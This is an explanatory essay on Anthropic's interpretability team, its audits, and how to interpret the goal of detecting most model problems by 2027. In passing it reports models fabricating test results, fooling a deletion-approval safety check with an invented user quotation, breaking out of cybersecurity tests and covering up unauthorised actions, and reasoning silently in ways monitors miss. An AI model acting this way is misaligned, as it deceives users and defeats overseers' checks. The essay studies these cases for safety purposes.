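# Anthropic's interpretability team and its goal of detecting most model problems by 2027

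## What interpretability, an audit and a release decision are

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model, rather than what the model outputs. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, has worked on it since its founding in 2021. In April 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which set a goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

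The goal matters in practice because several times a year Anthropic decides whether to release a new and usually more capable model, and it would like to know beforehand whether that model lies, cheats or pursues aims nobody gave it. This raises three questions: how the interpretability team has grown and its priorities have changed, whether Anthropic is meeting the goal, and whether the goal gives interpretability researchers any influence over which models the company releases.

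### Activations and features

A language model starts out as a huge collection of numbers, called weights, with more or less random values. During training, a computer feeds it text, checks how well it predicted the next word, and adjusts every weight so that the prediction would have been slightly better. Later rounds of training reward the kinds of answer the developer wants. Engineers choose the network's design, the data and the training procedure, but nobody chooses the individual weights or writes a rule such as "apologise when corrected". No programmer writes the model's answers in advance, as one would for a video game character. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who pioneered this research, likes to say that such systems are grown more than built, and Amodei compares the engineer to a gardener who supplies water, sunlight and a trellis but cannot predict the plant's exact shape.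 Anthropic can therefore look up any weight in Claude and still be unable to tell from the weights why Claude gave a particular answer.

Researchers mostly study the computation in progress. A language model turns the words it receives into long lists of numbers. A series of layers then computes new lists from the old ones, and the model turns the last list into the next word. The list at one layer and one point in the text is called an activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an article for general readers, describes activations as the numbers between the words going in and the words coming out. Activations change with every text, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same once training ends.

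Early on, Anthropic's researchers found a few positions in the list that each stood for one thing, as position 812 would if it meant only "France". Most positions, Amodei recounts, responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas, because a model represents more concepts than it has positions. A concept is usually spread over many positions in fixed proportions, which define a direction in the space of activations. A feature is a direction in that space that corresponds to a concept a person can recognise.

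If activations had only two numbers, the feature for "this is a test" might be the direction (0.6, 0.8). Researchers could measure how strongly an activation expresses that concept by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The activation (3, 4) would score 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, while (4, −3) would score 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0, although its numbers are just as large. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and researchers have to find the directions, which are unlabeled, with sparse autoencoders and other tools. They found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and Amodei suspects that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts.

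Now suppose that someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and gets the answer "Canberra". Suppose also that, as the model produced the answer, its activations scored high on a direction that otherwise responds to exam papers and quiz questions. The model was representing the question as a test, and no word of its output mentions this. An auditor with a behavioural method, which uses only a model's outputs, would record a correct answer and move on. An auditor with a white-box method, which uses the activations or the weights, could record the correct answer and the hidden representation as well. (Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. That reasoning is text the model has produced, so it counts as output, and reading it is a behavioural method.)

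The high score does not show that the representation affected the answer. To find out, researchers can strengthen or weaken a feature while the model runs and see whether the output changes. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. In the Canberra example, the answer would probably stay the same with the "test" feature switched off, and the finding would have little importance. It would matter a great deal if the model had been deciding whether to tell a user about a costly mistake and switching off the feature had changed its answer.

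### Why outputs can mislead an auditor

A case similar to the Canberra one occurred in a released line of models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a long simulated conversation with a user who had become heavily dependent on the model for emotional support. The model, an early version of Mythos 5.1, behaved well, declining to make major life decisions for the user and repeatedly pointing to friends, family and a therapist. The conversation didn't mention grading, but a tool that turns activations into English sentences produced descriptions such as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated" at several points. These descriptions were correct, since the conversation was part of an audit. From the transcript alone, an auditor would have concluded that the model treats vulnerable people well, but the internal readings support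 only the weaker finding that it does so when it represents the conversation as a test.

Deliberate deception makes the problem harder. Amodei compares questioning a model about its intentions to asking people whether they are terrorists. One can learn something from how they answer, but the method is unreliable because terrorists and innocent people would both say no. As a hypothetical example, if one model in a hundred is deceptive, and honest models pass an interview 99% of the time while deceptive models pass 98% of the time, passing would lower the probability that a model is deceptive only from 1% to 0.99%.

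Training adds to the problem. Developers adjust a model until its outputs look right, so we should expect good outputs both from a model with good aims and from one that has only learned to appear to have them. Amodei proposes treating interpretability like an exam paper that a teacher keeps out of the lessons. Developers would train on the model's outputs and use internal readings as a separate check. The check stays separate only if they don't train the model to produce readings that look good, and Amodei advises against such training in models meant for release. Even repeatedly looking at the readings and changing the training in response gradually makes the check less reliable.

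Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's work, reports that internal readings showed evaluation awareness in 26% of transcripts from SWE-bench, a set of programming test problems, and in under 1% of real conversations on Anthropic's chat service. An audit uses test results to draw conclusions about ordinary use, and those conclusions are less reliable if the model represents the two settings differently. The figures do not prove, however, that the models act differently when nobody is grading.

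An auditor can read a model's written reasoning, but that reasoning may not match what the model is actually doing. Anthropic uses this mismatch as its example of a hidden problem when describing the interpretability team's purpose. The September system card describes a case in which a model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, while internal readings suggested that it had made the choice before the reasoning. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 could control the contents of its written reasoning more reliably than nearly all earlier Claude models, and took this as weak evidence that the model's reasoning would be harder to monitor.

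Another case from the same document shows what white-box evidence can add even when the transcript already reveals a fault. In a coding session, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second version won decisively in test runs. It had not run any tests, because the session had no means of running code. An attentive reader could have caught this from the transcript alone, but could not have told whether the model was confused or making the result up, and those problems need different fixes. The internal readings described the passage as an invented account of an experiment, which points to fabrication.

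Testing can miss rare behaviours. If a model does something once in 10,000 conversations, an auditor who runs 10,000 conversations still has about a 37% chance of never seeing it. Anthropic regards this as an inherent limitation of behavioural evaluation. White-box methods can have the same limitation. An activation exists only while the model is processing a text, so an auditor who reads activations must still choose a text that brings the problem out.

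Auditors also need behavioural evidence, because models do harm through their actions. Watching those actions has caught serious problems. Outside evaluators found cases, disclosed in 2026, of Claude models breaking out of cybersecurity tests, which Anthropic's internal evaluations had missed.

### Audits, capability tests and misuse filters

An audit is a search for hidden or unwanted tendencies in a model, using white-box methods, behavioural methods or both. Anthropic calls its own audit of a new model an alignment assessment. For Mythos 5.1, this included a review of the training data, fixed sets of test questions, monitoring of employees' use of the model, reports from outside testers and white-box analysis. The largest behavioural part was automated, with other AI models running roughly 4,100 investigations of Mythos 5.1, most of them containing many conversations. The white-box analysis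 was narrower. Anthropic ran it on transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model, and reported the results in a chapter on how far the rest of the assessment can be trusted.

A capability test measures what a model can do if it tries, while an audit looks for what it is inclined to do. On two long virology tasks, for instance, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 mark at which Anthropic counts the skill as notable. These scores don't measure whether the model would help a terrorist or sabotage its makers.

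Capability tests depend on audits because a model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The score can't be trusted unless somebody has audited the model for that tendency. Anthropic therefore checked 800 transcripts from its biological and cybersecurity tests for signs of sandbagging and found none that would have affected the results. The check was based on the model's behaviour and did not use its internals.

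Misuse filters are separate programs that monitor a model's traffic and step in when a user seeks dangerous help. They protect against bad users, while an audit is mainly for finding bad tendencies in the model itself. Even a perfect misuse filter would not stop a model from lying to users about whether it had tested their code. Anthropic currently offers one model under two names, Fable and Mythos, with different filters. Fable, which anyone can use, has strict filters for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos goes to vetted organisations and has looser ones. In Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers requests that trip the cybersecurity filter.

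### From training to public release

Anthropic first trains a model on a large mixture of text from the internet, from licensed or private collections, and from other AI models. It then trains the model further to behave as an assistant with the values set out in Claude's constitution, a public document. During training it saves versions of the model, called snapshots, and tests many of them, so assessment begins long before the model is finished.

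Anthropic's employees use a new model before the public does. This could itself be dangerous, so the company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a review that comes before internal use. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, Anthropic introduced 24 hours of alignment testing before the model became available in its internal tools for agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the model's system card, staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about twelve lines of testing in parallel. They found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, but they missed the most concerning behaviours, which came to light later.

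Internal use then provides evidence, because Anthropic monitors it. In under 0.01% of the monitored outputs, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 getting around restrictions to finish a task. In one case, a safety check required a user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model satisfied it by attributing to the user a quotation the user had never written. Internal use also carries a risk, because a model working inside an AI company may have opportunities to tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. A flawed model could therefore do damage before any decision about public release.

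Four documents matter along this path:

- The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, and it sets out how the company decides on developing and deploying models.
- The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated public goals for safety work, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes as targets for open grading and not as hard commitments.
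- A Risk Report, due every three to six months, gives Anthropic's argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose taken together.
- A system card accompanies each new model and reports the tests, the alignment assessment and any change to the conclusions of the latest Risk Report.

Under the RSP, senior executives make the release decision. Anthropic can release a model to everyone, release it with stricter filters, restrict it to vetted customers, keep it for internal use, or train it again. Its newest public model, which it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* on November 9, 2026, again went out in two versions.

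No formula leads from the test results to one of these outcomes. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and reviews each system card at length, complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on the risks the RSP covers and then decides by feel, though he says the results are mostly good. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back "when something looks wrong". Better interpretability tools would help developers look inside a model but would not, on their own, oblige anyone to hold it back.

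## How the interpretability team grew and changed its priorities

The research behind these tools is older than Anthropic. Chris Olah spent four years at Google Brain, then one of Google's main AI research groups, building tools that show what a neural network has learned. Olah then led the interpretability team at OpenAI, left in December 2020, and helped start Anthropic with several colleagues. Olah described what the work there might achieve in a 2021 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*.

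### From image models to language models

At Google and OpenAI, Olah mostly studied models that process images. He looked for single neurons (positions in the network's lists of numbers) that responded to one recognisable thing, then traced the connections between them. One neuron, for example, responded to cars, partly by drawing on other neurons that responded to wheels. It became active when the wheels were in the lower part of the picture. Researchers call such a group of connected parts a circuit.

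Some neurons stood for more abstract ideas. In CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions, Olah's team found a neuron that responded to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana".

The obvious worry was the size of the largest models. Olah told 80,000 Hours that the largest circuit the researchers had carefully understood had about 50,000 weights, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. In a model with 200 billion weights, such a circuit would be one part in four million. Olah thought the gap could be closed because large models might be easier to understand in some ways, patterns that recur throughout a network might save a lot of work, and people might be willing to pay for a great deal of human labour if the stakes were high enough.

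Olah also considered fallbacks in case this failed. The best outcome would be to understand everything inside a powerful model and be confident that nothing in it was unsafe. If that was too ambitious, researchers might understand enough of the model to tell whether it was being manipulative at a given moment. Failing that, they might still catch some problems, though with no guarantee of catching them all, and get a second chance to build the system properly. Amodei's 2025 goal of "reliably" detecting most problems is closer to this last fallback than to complete understanding, though it requires more than catching problems by luck.

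Amodei writes that Anthropic's founders made interpretability a central part of the company's direction and decided to apply it to language models. In 2021 the interpretability team worked out basic mathematics for describing these models and wrote the software it needed to study them. It quickly found simple mechanisms that copy earlier text and continue patterns. It also found that most neurons responded to a mix of different concepts. Researchers call this overlap superposition, and it blocked progress for a while.

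The team got around this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to separate the jumbled concepts into features. In October 2023 the team reported that this worked on a tiny one-layer model. In May 2024 it reported millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling, although many people had doubted that the method would work on a large model. Two months later, in Anthropic's informal research notes, *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah made a new list of hurdles for the field and remarked on how different the list would have been a year earlier.

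By 2025 the team was again tracing circuits, now made of features, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. The team could follow some of the steps the model took to combine two facts or plan ahead. It was still following the plan Olah had brought from image models, which was to break the network into parts and then work out how the parts fit together.

### Who leads the team, and what the Alignment team does

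Anthropic's *Research Manager, Interpretability*, a job advertisement online in January 2026, still listed Olah as the team's research lead. The research lead does not manage everyone. In *Team Manager, Interpretability*, an advertisement from around April 2024, Anthropic explained that overseeing the research, engineering, projects and people in its larger research groups is too much for one person. It therefore pairs a technical lead, who sets the direction, with a manager, who handles hiring, careers and planning.

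Other researchers lead parts of the work. Josh Batson, a mathematician by training who had previously worked on biology and microscopy, was leading the circuits effort when he gave the Stanford lecture *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Jack Lindsey, first author of the 2025 paper that the lecture presented, wrote the statement of the team's priorities that Anthropic published in December 2026.

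The interpretability team shares its subject with a separate Alignment team. According to its web page, Anthropic's *Alignment*, that team develops methods and data for training Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest, and works out what sort of character Claude should have. It also tests whether models stay honest and harmless in a broad range of circumstances, and studies the safety measures around them. Roughly, the Alignment team tries to produce good behaviour and checks whether it has succeeded, while the interpretability team tries to explain what inside the model produces the behaviour.

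In practice, the work of the interpretability and Alignment teams overlaps. Anthropic lists its assessment of the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests, on the Alignment team's page. Lindsey cites the same assessment as an example of work in which the interpretability team has invested heavily. An audit that finds a problem is therefore often joint work, and it can be hard to tell how much interpretability contributed.

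### How large the team is

Anthropic has described the team's size mainly in job advertisements, and mainly in words rather than numbers. Besides the two advertisements for managers, there are two for engineers, both titled *Research Engineer, Interpretability*. One was online in April 2024, and a rewritten version was online in April 2026.

| Online in | Advertisement | What it tells about the team |
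|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Anthropic, team manager | Three subteams; "fast-growing"; seeking managers in San Francisco, New York or Seattle |
| April 2024 | Anthropic, research engineer | Seeking researchers and engineers in San Francisco or London |
| January 2026 | Anthropic, research manager | No open posts for managers; "actively growing" its engineers and scientists |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, research engineer | Engineering has become a bottleneck; seeking experienced engineers in San Francisco |

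These advertisements show that the team wanted to grow throughout the period, but not how much it grew. The only number they include is three subteams in 2024, each of which could have had four members or twelve. An estimate of about 50 people for late 2025 circulates online, but its compilers give no published source.

It is also unclear whether the team has grown as fast as the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that by late October 2026 Anthropic had filed an S-1, the document with which a company registers to sell shares to the American public. The article also reproduces a critic's list of the company's recent undertakings, including deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and an in-house chip design team. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business. A company on that scale needs many people who do no safety research, so the interpretability team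 could have doubled in size and still become a smaller part of Anthropic.

Anthropic lists 35 articles under interpretability, 50 under alignment and 38 under the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what models can do. Interpretability accounts for about 15% of the 231 articles listed across all seven research teams. These counts allow only a crude comparison, because one article may be the work of two people over a month or of 25 people over a year.

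Author lists are also a weak measure of the team's growth. The team's main papers of 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025 each have between 20 and 30 authors, but lists of similar length can hide growth. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the 2021 paper, lists Amodei and other founders who were busy running the company, as well as colleagues who built the computing systems that everyone at Anthropic used. The 2025 paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku lists mostly people who worked on interpretability itself. A bigger team also publishes more papers at once, so no single paper lists everybody.

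Recent author lists are also misleading because some of the people on them are not permanent staff. The Anthropic Fellows Program pays outside researchers to work on a project with the company's staff for a few months. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one such project, which Kola Ayonrinde led as a visiting fellow. The project improved a tool for reading the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Counting both Ayonrinde and Lindsey as team members would overstate the team's size by one.

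Anthropic has also invested in interpretability work outside the company. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability and investing in start-ups in the field, but he named no companies or amounts. Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up that builds interpretability tools, announced the same month that Anthropic was among the investors in its $50 million funding round.

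Amodei wanted researchers outside Anthropic to work on interpretability because he thought it was more likely to succeed if the whole scientific community took part. In his essay, he urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on it. He also warned that Anthropic would try to sell interpretability to industries that need to explain their decisions, such as mortgage lending, where the law can require explanations. He said competitors who disliked this could invest in interpretability too.

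### Why the work came to need so many engineers

Amodei also encouraged academics to work on interpretability, arguing that many parts of the field don't need huge computing resources. That is true for small models, but applying the same methods to a model like Claude turned out to be a large engineering problem, which explains much of the team's hiring.

Team members discussed the problem in a recorded conversation summarised by Strad, an AI safety blogger. The mathematics of a sparse autoencoder is fairly simple and stays the same as models get bigger. An autoencoder for a small model fits on a single graphics processor, the kind of chip AI models run on, but one for a commercial model is too big, so the team had to split it across many chips and decide where each part should go.

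A rough calculation with invented but plausible numbers shows how much storage this work could require. Suppose that an activation is a list of 10,000 numbers and that a computer uses two bytes to store each number. One activation then takes up 20 kilobytes. An autoencoder has to learn from a huge number of activations, and if the team collected one for each of 100 billion words, they would take up two petabytes, or two million gigabytes. The autoencoder would also be large, because it needs a direction for every feature. Storing 30 million directions of 10,000 numbers each would take 600 gigabytes, several times what one chip could hold in 2024.

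In the 2026 engineering advertisement, Anthropic mentions collecting petabytes of activations and running training jobs across thousands of chips. It compares training its interpretability tools to the first and largest stage of training a language model.

Even shuffling the data became difficult as the experiments grew. Activations from the same document tend to resemble one another, and an autoencoder that received them in their original order might learn patterns that come only from that order, so the team shuffles them first. This is easy when the data fit in one computer's memory, and much harder when they fill a room full of disks. Shuffling took more and more of the time, until the team stopped to design a new way of doing it.

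Strad reports that deciding how much to polish code is a regular part of the job. Researchers often write code for a single experiment and then throw it away, so polishing it would be wasted effort. But some code is needed for years, and a quick version of it slows everyone down. The team wants people who can tell the difference, which is one reason its engineers and scientists work together rather than in separate groups.

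Researchers have to change activations during the model's computation to strengthen or weaken a feature. Ordinary software for running a language model doesn't need to allow this, so the team maintains its own version.

The advertised salaries fit the claim that engineers had become the scarce resource. In 2026, the advertised range went up to $560,000 a year for interpretability engineers and $425,000 for managers. The comparison is loose because the engineering range probably covers more levels of seniority.

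The two engineering advertisements also differ in what the engineers would do. In 2024 Anthropic presented good infrastructure as a way to make research go faster. By April 2026 engineers were also expected to help bring the research into safety audits of the company's most capable models, "with real deadlines". Unlike a research project, an audit can't wait another month for a better shuffling method, because it has to be finished while the company is still deciding what to do with the model.

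### The change of priorities in December 2026

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on December 3, made the change official. For most of its history, the team mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts that people can interpret and describing how the parts work together. Lindsey writes that the team's priorities have "shifted substantially" over the past year. The team now concentrates on research that it expects to help with AI safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Counting from the date of the update, the longer-term work should help between June 2027 and June 2028.

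The team has also begun to describe models at different levels of detail. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a detailed study would trace how the feature for Dallas activates the one for Texas, and how Texas and "capital" together lead to Austin. A less detailed study might establish only that the model represents Texas before it answers, without explaining the connections. The less detailed result is often enough for an auditor, who can learn whether a model recognises a test without tracing everything that led to the recognition.

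Lindsey's first reason for the shift is that safety work needs interpretability now. Anthropic needs to understand misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intended, and to catch it during training and in use. It also wants to predict how its training will affect how future models behave.

Another reason is that written reasoning has become less useful for monitoring. A monitor can read the steps a model writes down in order to cheat on a task, but may see only the result if the model can work through those steps internally. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Since the two companies train their models separately, the trend is unlikely to be a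 quirk of Claude. These results don't show that models use silent reasoning to hide anything, but they do make a clean-looking transcript less reassuring than it used to be.

The team is also responding to incidents in which Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators can usually see from the logs what a model did, but they also want to know what it was "thinking" and what in its situation led to the decision.

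Suppose a model breaks into a company's server during a security exercise. The commands in the log could be identical whether the model thought the server was part of the exercise or recognised that it was real and carried on. In the first case, the remedy may be a better-designed exercise, but in the second, the fault lies in the model and its training needs to change. After its own incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, so it needs methods that find what those audits missed.

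For these reasons, the team now works on monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, which means improving tools that read activations, measuring how well they work, and putting them into use. It also works on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour after it has occurred and explaining them in a form the public can understand. The team continues its basic science on how models think and how they generalise, or carry over what they learn in training to new situations. For instance, a developer who finds that a model has learned to cheat on programming exercises might want to know whether it has also become more willing to lie to users.

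Explaining whole models is no longer the team's main focus, but the team has kept the tools that came out of that work. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new variety of sparse autoencoder, from another Fellows project, and called the technique valuable. The improved reading tool by Ayonrinde and Lindsey followed in October. Both help researchers get more useful readings from a model without a complete account of how it works.

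Anthropic used to make a serious case against the change in its own job advertisements. As recently as April 2026, it told applicants that a mechanistic understanding was "the most robust way to make advanced systems safe". The argument is that researchers can only check a monitor against the kinds of hidden reasoning they have thought of, so a new kind might get past it. If they understood every part of a model and how the parts interact, no problem could stay hidden. A team that spends its time on the next audit and the latest incident may never reach that understanding.

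But the team is still far from fully understanding a model. If Amodei's guess about the number of concepts is right, it had found about 3% or less of those in Claude 3 Sonnet, and a list of features is still far from an explanation of how they interact. Anthropic also keeps training more capable models, and some have already done damage outside the laboratory. A method that catches part of the problem next year may do more good than a complete one that arrives too late for the models it was meant for. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had reached a similar view a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues announced a turn from ambitious reverse engineering to problems they could help solve directly. The two groups follow each other's work, so their agreement is not quite independent confirmation, but both had spent years on the more ambitious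 programme before moving away from it.

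## What "reliably detect most model problems by 2027" means

The interpretability team can give up on explaining whole models and still meet Amodei's goal, because the goal is only to detect problems. It is less clear how good the detection has to be, because Amodei did not define any of the goal's terms. He gave it only one sentence, in a passage urging more researchers to join the field. He wrote that Anthropic was aiming to get to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The quotation marks around the phrase are his, which may mean that people at Anthropic were already using it.

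### The goal beside Amodei's other forecasts

Amodei published the essay on April 24, 2025, and made two other forecasts in it. He would "bet strongly" that, on the field's current course, interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (by 2030 to 2035). He called such a tool an "MRI for AI". He also thought that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. By this he means an AI model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at once, a description he repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026).

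On these dates, interpretability tools that can reliably diagnose models might arrive years after AI reaches genius-level ability. Amodei said he was worried about this, and described a race between interpretability and model intelligence.

The 2027 goal may describe the same achievement as the MRI. Amodei used the word "reliable" for both, and he wanted the MRI to have a high probability of identifying a wide range of issues, which is nearly a paraphrase of reliably detecting most problems. If they are the same, Anthropic was trying to do in 20 to 32 months (depending on how one reads "by 2027") what its chief executive would bet on only over 5 to 10 years. A company can reasonably aim for an earlier date than its chief executive would bet on, but it would mean that Amodei probably expected Anthropic to miss the date.

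The other reading is that the goal is an intermediate step toward the MRI. The MRI is supposed to diagnose problems as well as detect them, map a model's mental strengths and weaknesses, and work on models far more capable than those of 2025. A tool could detect most problems in the Claude models of 2027 without doing all of that. This reading fits the rest of the essay better. Amodei wrote that the race was not all-or-nothing and that every advance would help, so it would make sense to aim for a cruder detector in time for the first very powerful models. But he never said that this was the plan, and this reading also favors Anthropic because it makes the goal easier to meet.

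The press did not always distinguish the 2027 goal from the finished MRI. Gülen (2025) reported the goal correctly in the first sentence of *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, but "decode" in the headline suggests something much closer to the MRI.

### What counts as detecting a problem

Detecting a problem means establishing that it exists, which does not require being able to explain or fix it. In the browser game case, the internal readings pointed to fabrication, but they did not show what in the model's training had taught it to invent test results, and they did not stop it from doing so again.

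In his medical comparison, Amodei separates detecting a problem from fixing it. A doctor uses an MRI to diagnose a disease, prescribes a drug, and then takes another MRI to see whether the drug is working. Anthropic's equivalent of the drug is mostly further training. The company could therefore fully meet its detection goal and still have many known flaws that it cannot fix. It already releases models with some known flaws. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and it discusses undiscovered misalignment separately.

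Ruling a problem out is much harder than detecting one. Amodei complained in 2025, among other things, that developers struggle to rule out harmful behaviour. He hoped that looking inside models might one day let developers block every jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent). A tool that finds eight problems out of ten cannot rule anything out, but a company deciding whether to release a model mainly wants to know that nothing terrible is left. In the Risk Report, Anthropic claims that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive (present across most situations) is "very unlikely" in its models. It bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, a review of how it trained the models in question, and the alignment assessment. Each of these alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat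 unlikely". A better detector would strengthen only the alignment assessment.

It is also unclear whether a problem has to be active when the tool finds it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compares a model to a clockwork watch that keeps good time today but has a worn part, so that someone who opens it can see it will break down next month. In principle, he writes, interpretability could let researchers work out what a model would do in situations they can't test. Finding that a model is ready to lie under conditions that have not yet come up is closer to prediction than to detection in the ordinary sense, such as recognising a lie while the model is telling it, and would be far more valuable before a release.

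Amodei's wording also doesn't require interpretability to find problems that other methods missed. If behavioural tests have already caught a model cheating and a white-box tool then finds the same cheating, that counts as a success for interpretability, although Anthropic has learned little new.

### Which problems, and most of what?

Amodei wanted the MRI to find tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit, which gives some idea of what he meant by problems. Elsewhere in the essay he mentioned dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, and the mistakes that a normally accurate model makes when summarising a financial document. VentureBeat, writing for businesses, focused on mistakes, including hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

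These lists call for different tools. If a model states something that it internally represents as false, a white-box method may find the mismatch. But a model that has learned the wrong date for a battle may have much the same activations as when it is right. In 2027, a bank could reasonably say that interpretability misses most of the problems it cares about, while a safety researcher assessing the same tools could say that they detect most of the problems that matter to safety.

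"Most" is ambiguous too. It could refer to kinds of problem, the number of times they occur, or the harm they do, and these measures can give very different results. Suppose a model has 10 severe problems and 90 minor ones, and a tool finds 60 of the minor ones and none of the severe ones. It has found 60% of the problems, which is most of them by count. But if each severe problem does 100 times as much harm as a minor one, the total harm is 10 × 100 + 90 × 1 = 1,090 units, and the problems the tool found account for 60 of those, or about 5.5%. A tool that found only the 10 severe problems would score 10% by count and 92% by harm.

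Counting occurrences would give yet another answer. A model might exaggerate how well a task went in millions of conversations but sabotage a computer system only twice. A tool that caught only the exaggeration would find nearly all the occurrences.

Measuring problems by harm best fits Amodei's reasons for setting the goal, since his essay is mainly about deception, loss of control and weapons. It is also the hardest measure to apply, because the worst problems have not yet done their damage. The problems a tool misses may be worse than those it finds, because a model has more reason to hide a plan to deceive its developers than a weakness in arithmetic. In its August risk assessment, Anthropic lists as one limitation the possibility that some misalignment appearing only in certain contexts is both harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

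Whatever the unit, "most" means more than half of a total, and nobody knows the total for a real model. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two audit teams could do something similar. If one team found 30 problems, another team working separately found 20, and 12 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 30 × 20 / 12 = 50, and together the teams would have found 38. (These numbers are also invented.) But the estimate assumes that every problem is about equally easy to catch. It would leave out problems that both teams are bound to miss, which are the ones Anthropic has most reason to worry about. The alternative is to plant problems in test models deliberately, so that the total is known from the start.

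### Two numbers for "reliably"

A tool that flagged every model would never miss a problem, but it would be useless. To judge reliability, we need both the detection rate (the share of flawed models the tool flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound models it flags by mistake). We also need some idea of how common the flaw is.

As another invented example, suppose that 1% of new models have a serious hidden flaw, and that a tool detects the flaw 80% of the time and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Testing 10,000 new models would, on average, give the following results.

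| | Tool raises a flag | Tool finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with the flaw | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound models | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All models | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Of the 575 flagged models, only 80 have the flaw, so a flag raises the chance of a flaw from 1% to about 14%. Of the 9,425 models that are not flagged, 20 have the flaw, so a model without a flag has about a 0.2% chance of having it.

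An executive who held back every model flagged by a tool with these rates would usually be holding back one without the flaw, even though many people would call the tool reliable. The flag is still useful because it raises the probability of the flaw about 14-fold and shows auditors where to look. A second positive result, from another test with the same rates, would raise that probability from 14% to about 72%, but only if the two tests make their mistakes independently. Two tools that read the same activations may well make mistakes on the same models.

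The clean result is less impressive than it looks, because a flaw was already unlikely. It cuts the chance of a flaw to about a fifth of what it was, while the hypothetical interview described earlier barely changed it. But if the flaw could lead to a catastrophe, the remaining chance of one in 500 may still be too high.

Which rate to improve depends on what Anthropic wants the tool for. Raising the detection rate to 99% would cut the chance of a flaw after a clean result to about 0.01%, but it would barely improve the accuracy of flags, which would be right about 17% of the time. Reducing false alarms from 5% to 0.5% would make flags right about 62% of the time but barely change the chance of a flaw after a clean result.

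False alarms also add up. Detecting "most model problems" implies searching each model for many kinds of problem. If auditors look for 20 kinds, with a 5% false-alarm rate for each and independent errors, they will flag about 64% of sound models at least once. They could require stronger evidence for each flag, but then they would miss more real problems.

### Whether the date still stands

"By 2027" can mean before January 1, 2027, or before the end of that year. The second reading is reasonable because "by Friday" usually includes Friday. Anthropic has less than four weeks left on the first reading and nearly 13 months on the second.

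In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei wrote that a feasible goal for 2026 was to train Claude so that it almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution. The next defence he listed was interpretability, as an independent check on whether the training had worked. He reported that Anthropic had begun to use it in audits before release to look for deception, scheming, power-seeking and a tendency to behave differently during evaluations, but he gave no date by which those audits should catch most problems.

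The closest thing to a successor to the 2027 goal is a more modest one that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 and later archived in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). It aimed for interpretability to add "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" by October 1, 2026.

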